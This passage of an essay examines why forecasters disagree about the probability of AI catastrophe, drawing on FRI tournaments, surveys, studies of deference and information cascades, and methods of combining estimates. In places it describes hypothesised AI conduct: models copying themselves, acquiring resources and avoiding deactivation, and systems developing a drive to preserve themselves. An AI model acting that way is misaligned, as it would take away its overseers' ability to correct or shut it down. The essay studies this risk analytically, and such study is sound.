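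Added detail therefore raises the probability people assign to a scenario when it should lower it. A vivid account of how an AI takes over can raise P(doom), and a vivid plan for preventing a takeover can lower it. Some people in the Linda study probably took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, which may explain part of the result. Wording also changes how often the error appears. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the larger share. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the same error.

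People tend to judge an event more likely when they consider the ways it could happen separately, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In a study that Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, 120 Stanford undergraduates estimated the share of American deaths due to various causes. Those who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave an average of 58%, while the averages from those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figures were 32% as one category and 53% in parts. The deaths covered were the same, but the separate parts brought more cases to mind. Unpacking catastrophe into engineered pathogens, hacked weapons and slow loss of control should therefore raise P(doom), and unpacking survival into the ways things could turn out well should lower it. Soares's fifteen conditions may raise it, because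 they also work as a list of fifteen ways to fail.

People give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons why a car won't start. People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several branches removed. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing causes, but it was only 14%.

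The same neglect can bias an estimate of AI risk in either direction. The percentage point or two Carlsmith allows for catastrophes outside his six premises may be too small for this reason. Soares faces the opposite problem, because a list of known requirements for survival makes it easy to forget ways to survive that nobody has thought of. He told Carlsmith that most of his remaining hope lies in such a surprise.

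## Why people who hear the same arguments stay apart

Soares and Carlsmith read each other's reasoning, answered it point by point and conceded what they could, but their estimates remained far apart. Larger groups that tried the same thing had much the same result. Part of the reason is that people begin with different estimates before they weigh any argument about AI, depending on which past events they think AI resembles.

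A family planning a new kitchen might add up the days for plumbing, tiling and painting and conclude that the job needs four weeks. This is the inside view, which means judging a case from its own details. If they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took and learn that most needed three months, they are taking the outside view. The neighbours' kitchens are their reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate. The outside view often gives a better estimate for kitchens, because the neighbours' times include delays that nobody thinks to list, such as late deliveries and burst pipes.

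Estimating a base rate requires a record of similar cases. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses centuries of data on natural plagues to get a base rate of about 25% per century, or 20% between now and 2100, before allowing for better medicine. No such record exists for a species building something more intelligent than itself, so forecasters have to use records of other kinds of events.

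### Which past cases AI resembles

The obvious reference class for AI is new technologies. A forecaster might count 100 major ones, from the steam engine to genetic engineering, none of which killed everyone. By a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has never happened in *n* tries has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening on the next. For 100 technologies, that is about 1%. A forecaster who counts 1,000 gets 0.1%, so even people who agree on the class can start with estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

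AI may not belong in the same category as steam engines, which don't make plans or try to stay switched on. People also learned to handle earlier technologies through accidents that most of humanity survived. And a technology that had killed everyone would have left nobody to look back, so anyone studying history will find no human extinction in it, however large the risks were.

Someone who starts from failed predictions of the end of the world will begin with a probability of AI catastrophe close to zero, because people have announced dates for many centuries and every one so far has passed. This record is a good reason not to believe a warning merely because the person giving it is certain. It is a poor guide to the hazard itself, because it would also have been a reason not to worry about nuclear war in 1962, and because many of those predictions came from scripture or numerology and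 offered no mechanism that anyone could check.

A narrower reference class contains only false alarms about technology. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full report on FRI's project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, quotes a sceptic who compared AI risk to Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. Little went wrong that night, but engineers had spent years correcting the code, so the alarm may have been false or it may have prompted the repairs that prevented failures.

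The participants who worried about AI started from the animals that humans displaced. Most large mammals in the Americas and Australia died out after people arrived, and someone who starts from those cases may begin with an estimate of tens of percent. But most smaller mammals survived, and rats have done very well. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the project after learning more about how often other species went extinct once humans appeared. Humans were also the displacing species in every case, so hundreds of extinctions are closer to one observation than to hundreds. A sceptic added that nobody has ever tried to hunt down every last cockroach. The concerned participants replied that a species can lose its habitat to someone who has no interest in it.

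Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would carry on safely beside something smarter than they are.

One participant sensibly concluded from the confusion that when different reference classes suggest different starting credences, nobody should start out extremely confident. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to the technology class, with a starting credence of 0.1%, and 10% weight to the displaced-species class, with a starting credence of 30%. Her blended credence is 3.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the class she thinks less apt. To stay at 0.12%, roughly where FRI's sceptics ended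 up, she would have to give the species class a weight of less than one in a thousand. A sceptic can fairly reply that anyone can invent a frightening class and demand a little weight for it. A large part of the disagreement between the two sides is over how much weight to give such classes.

People who find the same argument equally strong can still stay apart if they started from different estimates. Suppose Sam starts at 0.1% and Pia at 30%, and both think the case for AI catastrophe is ten times more likely to look this strong if the danger is real than if it isn't. Each should then multiply their odds by ten, the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Sam rises to about 1% and Pia to about 81%, so the gap between them grows from about 30 percentage points to about 80.

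### The tournament of 2022

FRI's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants with different starting points, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or existential risk generally. Over four stages, they first forecast alone and then revised their forecasts and written reasons in teams. To encourage them to argue, FRI paid extra for reasons that persuaded others.

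It also needed a way to reward good forecasts about 2100 within the forecasters' lifetimes, so it used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had tested the method by randomly assigning people to it. Their forecasts were as accurate as those of people scored on actual outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. But the test needed questions whose answers the researchers could check. On a question about 2100, the method rewards a forecaster equally for correctly predicting the others' forecasts whether those forecasts are right or wrong.

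| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (kills more than 10% of people within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The specialists gave higher figures than the superforecasters throughout, but the two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the specialists were people who work on AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. So some of the disagreement about AI must come from differing views of how fragile the world is in general.

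Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, even among the most active participants. Several participants offered explanations in comments on the announcement. One had a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that a comment thread could handle such complicated questions and wished he could have called people. A third, who had spent a lot of time on LessWrong, had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI was hype, and so had no explanation ready for them.

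The specialists' 3% estimate may not be what AI researchers in general would give after the same effort, because people who stay for months to debate extinction risk are probably not typical of their fields. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

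Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in their peer-reviewed paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners who weighed evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

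The overestimate does suggest that these participants had spent too much time among people who agreed with them. The contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts is weaker evidence, because an unbiased person who believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The short-range results also don't show who deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters scored about equally on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

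### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. FRI designed its 2023 project partly to test this. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to name evidence that would change their minds.

FRI recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had estimated the probability of extinction by AI at below 1% in the tournament. It also chose eleven concerned participants whom it expected to give estimates above 10%, starting from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project. Because FRI selected the two groups for their differing estimates, the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how far apart experts are in general.

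The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, everyone debated on a forum and met one opponent at a time by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator. FRI asked them to summarise each other's views before arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

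The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to news that governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five people raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The arguments themselves probably moved the medians even less than the overall changes suggest.

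Rosenberg and colleagues don't think misunderstanding explains the disagreement. At the end of the project each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists matched well. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was hard and that competition would make companies careless. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought a long series of things would all have to go wrong, and doubted that an AI could kill people in every remote place. As FRI's researchers acknowledge, people can repeat an argument without understanding it well, and a deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks. But the result is evidence against the idea that sceptics hadn't heard the case.

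Much of the dispute was about what counts as evidence. One sceptic said that "reality usually overwhelms theory". The concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, and thought base rates were little help with something so new. As with Carlsmith and Soares, sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps leading to extinction, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival.

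### The search for a question that would settle it

FRI asked the participants to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Cruxes are questions whose answers would change their estimates. They considered about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%.

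FRI worked through the effect for a typical pair, called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and would barely move whatever the answer. Yael started at 22.9% and would rise to 30.5% on a yes, widening the gap between them, or fall to 19.4% on a no, narrowing it. Both thought a no more likely, so on average they expected the answer to narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by a little over one point, or about 5%. Most of the narrowing would come from concerned people becoming less worried if nothing happened, and very little from sceptics becoming more worried.

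The sceptics were still open to evidence. Their median estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1% if METR had reported such abilities, but they thought such a report very unlikely. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% also can't consistently expect it to change much, because if she thought it had a good chance of reaching 10% within a few years, it should already be well above 0.1%.

The answers to some questions would have widened the gap. FRI asked what would happen if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, said that their estimates had halved by 2030. This was one of the most informative questions on the list for the concerned group, but it was completely uninformative for the median sceptic. Sceptics cared much more than the concerned group about whether superforecasters would change their minds.

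The concerned participants did not agree among themselves either. FRI asked what they would think if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Given ten minutes to answer, the group treated this as one of the most alarming things that could happen. After about an hour's thought, the median member said it would lower their estimate, presumably because disasters on that scale could force governments to act. One person's estimate after such events was 90% and another's was 6%. If the same event can raise some people's estimates and lower others', learning that it has happened may not bring those estimates closer.

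The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle's reference to "the limits of adversarial collaboration" is fair. The project involved 22 people over two months, with questions chosen in 2023, so it can't rule out a better crux. But it does make it unlikely that the camps would converge just by talking to each other.

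### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps' estimates were much closer together for the wider set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years, from extinction to a collapse in wellbeing. FRI also asked about each part of that period separately.

| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
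| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

Each row is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to the totals. The concerned group expects the danger to come this century if it comes at all, while the sceptics spread the risk over the whole millennium. Many sceptics considered their own low figures worryingly high.

The two groups agree partly because the question is broad enough for them to reach similar totals while fearing quite different things. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a collapse in wellbeing by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. The concerned group's median estimate that an AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%.

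The two groups also disagree about catastrophes that would leave survivors. When FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

### Whether knowledge or concern comes first

Most AI researchers have never spent weeks on the arguments about AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level, and found that their opinions tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.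 Field linked beliefs whose correlation was as low as 0.25, so the groups are only loose tendencies. Over three quarters of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also asked how familiar people were with certain ideas. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that resources and survival help with almost any goal. The people least familiar with such concepts worried least.

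Knowledge may raise concern. A researcher who has never come across instrumental convergence may think that the off switch solves the problem. Concern may also lead people to read, since few people study instrumental convergence unless they already suspect that AI could be dangerous. Field's fourth concept, coherent extrapolated volition, makes the second explanation more likely. It is Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. People mostly come across it in the circles where he is read, so knowing the term may reflect whom they spend time with more than how much they understand about AI.

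A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these readings, and this one also has sampling problems. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship to which Field also belonged. Their scores differ sharply from the rest (they averaged 1.57 out of 5 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics), but a group this small, mostly from one programme, is a weak basis for any claim about safety researchers in general.

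The Harvard event gives a little evidence about cause, because it recorded people's estimates before and after they heard the case. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions and objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Hearing the argument for the first time seems to raise concern, at least for an evening and among people who chose to come. The audience had also just heard a speaker who wanted high numbers, which may have affected their answers.

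Before the talk, however, attendees who knew more about the subject did not give higher estimates than those who knew less. FRI's sceptics read the case and questioned specialists for hours, and their estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%. A first exposure to the arguments probably moves many people, and further exposure few. Much of the correlation Field found is probably explained by who chooses to keep reading.

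### How much is about progress, and how much about what follows

People who disagree about catastrophe may expect different things from the technology, or expect the same technology to have different consequences. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in Lex Fridman podcast interviews. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, which they sorted into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared arguments from people who had never debated each other. Among 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 82% contradicted each other, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs.

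The contradictions came mainly from causal claims and forecasts, and rarely from claims about current facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of AI and neither wants humanity to end, but they differ on how fast AI capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun argues that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He is taking an outside view, judging AI by the record of earlier technologies. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

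Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and three quarters of the arguments left at least one premise unstated, so the language models had to supply it. Two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. Koçak and colleagues do not claim that the stated reasons produced the opinions. Even so, their findings match those of FRI's much slower method, and in the 2022 tournament the most and least worried forecasters largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators.

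The FRI sceptics and concerned group gave similar probabilities, 90% and 88%, that AI will surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. If we assume for simplicity that all the risk depends on such AI, the chance of catastrophe once it exists is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Under that assumption, the two groups disagree almost entirely about what happens after such AI arrives.

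The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about how quickly AI would progress and spread. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow advances in robotics, and slow adoption by businesses. They gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The sceptics' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 2%, and the concerned group's was 43%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than anyone in the concerned group.

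Agreeing on growth would not have settled the participants' disagreement about risk. Ten of the 22 thought very fast growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

A more recent survey gives a rough estimate of how much AI progress affects forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey wave that its expert panel completed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. FRI asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, under two assumptions about AI in 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

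| Experts' median chance of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median forecast for 2100 is five times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. The ratio between specialists and superforecasters on the same kind of event in 2022 was similar, at 12% to 2.13%. In principle, then, a disagreement about the pace of AI could produce a gap of that size by itself.

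Different expectations about progress can't explain the whole gap in the adversarial collaboration. The concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics', and removing a factor of five would still leave them more than 30 times apart. On the question about the death of 60% of people, the ratio was 32, and removing the same factor would leave about six. This calculation is rough, because the factor of five comes from a panel of different people who were asked about a different event. But it suggests that expectations about progress account for a substantial minority of the disagreement between the two groups, and for more of it among forecasters nearer the middle.

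The rest of the disagreement is about what goals capable systems would have and how people would respond to those systems. FRI's sceptics accepted that an AI could develop dangerous goals but saw no reason to think such goals much more likely than harmless ones. They expected systems that learn from human writing to absorb human values. Concerned participants replied that a system can imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the motives behind it.

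Forecasters in the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed on the same question as Carlsmith and Soares had in 2022. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. The others were less sure that such warnings would come in time, or that anyone would act on them.

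## Taking the number from other people

Most people who quote a P(doom) have not spent even an afternoon debating it, and they take the figure at least partly from someone else. This is deference, which means adopting a credence because others hold it, without assessing the reasons for it.

Deferring to experts is often sensible. A patient who can't read an X-ray should trust a radiologist, who has compared thousands of earlier readings with what surgeons later found, and whose colleagues would usually read the image the same way. But nobody has a record of correctly forecasting extinctions, and AI specialists disagree with each other. The commentator Richard Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, and the middle half of estimates ran from 1% to 25%. He asks what a non-expert can do with such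 figures, since people can usually trust an expert consensus and this field has none. Even with this spread, someone who privately puts the risk at one in a million should wonder why so few researchers agree.

### Ten opinions from one argument

Suppose Lena thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then meets ten people who all think it probably will. She judges that each of them is twice as likely to hold that opinion if the danger is real as if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. If she doubles her starting odds of 1 to 99 ten times, she reaches 1,024 to 99, or about 91%.

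Now suppose all ten read the same essay and simply believed it. Lena has heard one piece of evidence ten times, so she should double her odds only once, to 2 to 99, or about 2%. Most real cases lie in between. If nine of the ten also checked the essay for mistakes, and Lena gives each check a likelihood ratio of 1.1, she should end at about 4.5%. Double counting can also push an estimate down, for example when someone hears ten people repeat one remark by LeCun and counts it as ten expert dismissals.

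In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that AI safety workers were making this mistake about timelines, the dates by which they expect very advanced AI. He thought few people who named a date had worked it out themselves, so they might all be treating each other's dates as independent when the dates came from the same ten or so people. He suggested that more openness about deference could also help discussions of P(doom).

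A commenter on Clarke's post gave an example from 2018, when more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When he asked why, they answered that smart people they trusted were saying so, and a couple of them traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached that level about a year later, as Hassabis had predicted. But the dozen people's agreement added almost no evidence beyond his word, because they would have agreed just as much if he had been wrong.

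Another commenter warned that people can defer without noticing. A listener who hears that AI is ten years away for some technical reason may think the reason persuaded her, when in fact she trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments or never heard them.

In experiments, people often fail to correct for shared sources. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion that came from one primary source as in one that came from several independent sources, even straight after saying that independent sources were more believable. People made better judgements in later experiments that made it obvious which sources were independent. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* describes a mock social media feed on which participants treated agreement from one source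 and from several alike after a few posts, but gave more weight to independent sources as the posts accumulated. People following the AI debate rarely get such clear signals, because experts who announce a P(doom) seldom say whose views shaped it.

### How a crowd can stop learning

Deference can also keep new evidence from reaching the group. In what economists call an information cascade, people decide one after another, see what others chose, and eventually ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) explains that watching others can pool information efficiently, but that a cascade can stop learning completely.

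Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced cascades with two urns. Participants took turns privately drawing a marble from the same unidentified urn and publicly guessing which urn it was. Suppose one urn holds two red marbles and one black, and the other holds one red and two black. If the first two people draw red, both guess the mostly red urn. If the third person draws black, she can infer that the others drew red. Two reds and a black still favour the mostly red urn by two to one, so she guesses it too. Everyone after her is in the same position and guesses the same urn, whatever they draw. After a hundred identical guesses, the group still knows only the first two draws, and there is a 20% chance that everyone is wrong.

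Anderson and Holt saw cascades in most of the rounds where rational players would have started one. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) tested whether careful reasoning caused them and found little support for that explanation. The rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better. But cascades that do form can be hard to stop. In another experiment, participants whose better private information contradicted the crowd broke only about a third of them.

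A strict cascade seems unlikely when people state honest probabilities, because a probability reveals more about a person's evidence than a choice between two options does. If one researcher says 70% and the next says 55%, listeners can tell that the second has seen something less alarming. Cascades are more likely when people face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to sign an open letter or join an AI safety group. Double counting can happen without a cascade, so it is probably the more common problem with P(doom).

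### Whom AI safety workers follow

Clarke tested his suspicion with an October 2022 survey, in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy whose report on timelines many in the field had used. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Next came Christiano, Yudkowsky, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

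These results partly support Clarke. A few names dominated, and the survey's analysts thought Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar enough arguments to count as one cluster. Someone who follows all three may have less independent evidence than it seems. But many respondents said they relied mainly on their own judgement. That share may be too high, because respondents chose whether to take part and forum users admire independent thinking. A respondent who had spent an hour with Cotra's report might also have counted the resulting view as her own. The survey was about dates, so it doesn't show how much people defer on P(doom).

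In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people attending its summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar outcome caused by AI.

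A critic of the summit survey objected that its organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that group, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. One organiser replied that attendees had decided by vote which memos got the most attention, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. The objection about memos mostly concerned a question on priorities, but the objection about invitations also applies to the 25% figure, because people who find the risk negligible seldom become leaders in AI safety.

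### Who joins, and who stays

Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments about AI risk. Of these, 900 come away with a P(doom) of 1% and 100 with 30%, so the average is 3.9%. Half of the people at 30% then take jobs in AI safety, and so do 2% of the others. The new field has 50 people at 30% and 18 at 1%, an average of about 22%. Nobody has deferred to anyone or changed their mind, but an outsider who polls the specialists gets a figure more than five times the average of everyone who studied the arguments.

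Other subjects have the same problem. A commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards the existence of God, compared with 16% of all philosophers surveyed. The specialists know the arguments best, but many of them chose the subject because they already believed.

Selection also affects which arguments people hear. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated the chance of doom at around 10%. He argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years building the case for AI risk and that no group had put similar effort into the case against. He quoted a colleague's comparison with Christian apologists, who have ready answers to every common objection, partly because few unbelievers make a career of arguing with them. Someone whose first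 reaction to AI risk is "one in a million" will usually do something else instead of developing the strongest case for that view.

The colleague conceded that biologists who defend evolution also have better-prepared answers than their opponents, and the biologists are right. So a newcomer who loses an argument to a specialist should change their mind less than if both had prepared equally, but the specialist's better preparation is no evidence that the specialist is wrong. FRI's adversarial collaboration put some of the missing preparation into the sceptical side, and its sceptics hardly changed their estimates.

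People who stay in capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, are also a selected group. Only about eighteen of Field's respondents worked in industry, but they agreed more strongly than the academics or the safety researchers that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5. Someone who comes to believe that their employer may help to kill everyone is more likely to leave, as Coxon did, and each such departure lowers the average P(doom) among those who remain. Some worried people stay to work on safety, as Hubinger does, so the effect is probably weaker in companies with large safety teams.

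The safety researchers in Field's survey were more inclined than the industry respondents to think that existing methods could produce AGI, with an average of 3.57 against 2.29. People may therefore go into AI safety because they expect more from AI, and that expectation can be correct. FRI found that both the specialists and the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had underestimated how far AI would progress by mid-2025.

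Selection continued inside that tournament, where 51% of the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. One forum commenter thought the superforecasters were used to spending their free time on such projects, whereas a specialist who stayed for months had made an unusual choice and might also be unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. Among those who stayed, 44% of the specialists had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk, against 11% of the superforecasters. It's unclear from the dropout rates alone whether the people who left were less worried or just busier.

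### When a number becomes a badge

People who argue online about AI risk often call each other "doomer" or "accelerationist" (someone who wants AI development to go faster). Once listeners can tell a speaker's camp from a number, the speaker can lose friends or standing by changing it. Sempere described this kind of pressure in his own circle, where he felt that people expected him to accept Soares's criticism of Carlsmith's method outright rather than give it some weight. He also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to raise their estimates, and he suspected social incentives. But newcomers there also meet people who build the most advanced systems, which could be a good reason to change an estimate.

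The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's post, described a related habit that he called anti-deference. When a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that current methods can't lead to AGI, people who distrust him may become more convinced that AGI is near. Likewise, an accelerationist may grow calmer whenever Yudkowsky sounds alarmed.

Psychologists have found that discussion among like-minded people tends to push their average view further in the direction it already leaned, which they call group polarization. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie studied residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They had small groups from the same city discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder participants were on average more liberal and those from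 Colorado Springs more conservative, even in anonymous answers, and views within each group had become more alike. People in such groups hear mostly arguments for one side, and they may also want the others' approval.

Both pressures probably exist in AI circles, but there is little direct evidence that they have raised or lowered anyone's P(doom). Field's respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. This gap may mean that political preferences shaped technical beliefs, but someone who believes the off switch will work also has a good reason to want AGI sooner.

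Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed opinions, and Field suggests that people may hold stable worldviews and defend them. Only 87 people were left at that stage, and each text took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

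The summit survey is some evidence against strong conformity. Polarization should narrow the range of views within a group, but these respondents' estimates ran from 5% to 95%. On average, they also slightly favored spending less of the field's resources on misaligned AI taking over, the danger most people associate with doomers.

### Ways to combine two estimates

An outsider who wants to defer equally to FRI's concerned group, at 20%, and its sceptics, at 0.12%, has to combine their numbers.

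| Method | Combined estimate | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 10% | One side is right, and she can't tell which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | Both judged much the same evidence, with errors in opposite directions |
| Combine as separate evidence, if both started at 1% | 2.9% | Each side has evidence that the other lacks |
| Combine as separate evidence, if both started at 50% | 0.03% | Same, but with a much higher starting point |

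To take the geometric mean of odds, she converts 20% to odds of 0.25 and 0.12% to odds of 0.0012, multiplies them, and takes the square root. This gives odds of about 0.017, or a probability of 1.7%. She gets the same result whether she combines the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. For evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, that result is 4.9%. With the simple average, she gets 25% if she combines first and 22% if each side updates first.

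However, the geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.17%, while the simple average would have stayed at 10%. This matters because people are bad at telling tiny probabilities apart, as FRI's experiment with odds showed. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers were.

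The last two methods treat each opinion as new evidence, so their results depend on how people reached their numbers. If two people both started at 1% and reached 10% after seeing entirely different evidence, each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 11. Someone who knows about both should multiply the starting odds by 121 and reach about 55%. If the two had reached 10% by reading the same essay, the combined answer would still be 10%. If both had started at 50% and seen different evidence, that evidence would have been reassuring, and the combined answer would be about 1.2%. Choosing between these results requires knowing where each person started and what evidence they saw.

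Taking the median of a large group avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on who is in the group. If FRI had recruited twelve sceptics and ten concerned participants instead of eleven of each, the median for all 22 would have been a sceptic's figure.

### Whether to move toward people who disagree

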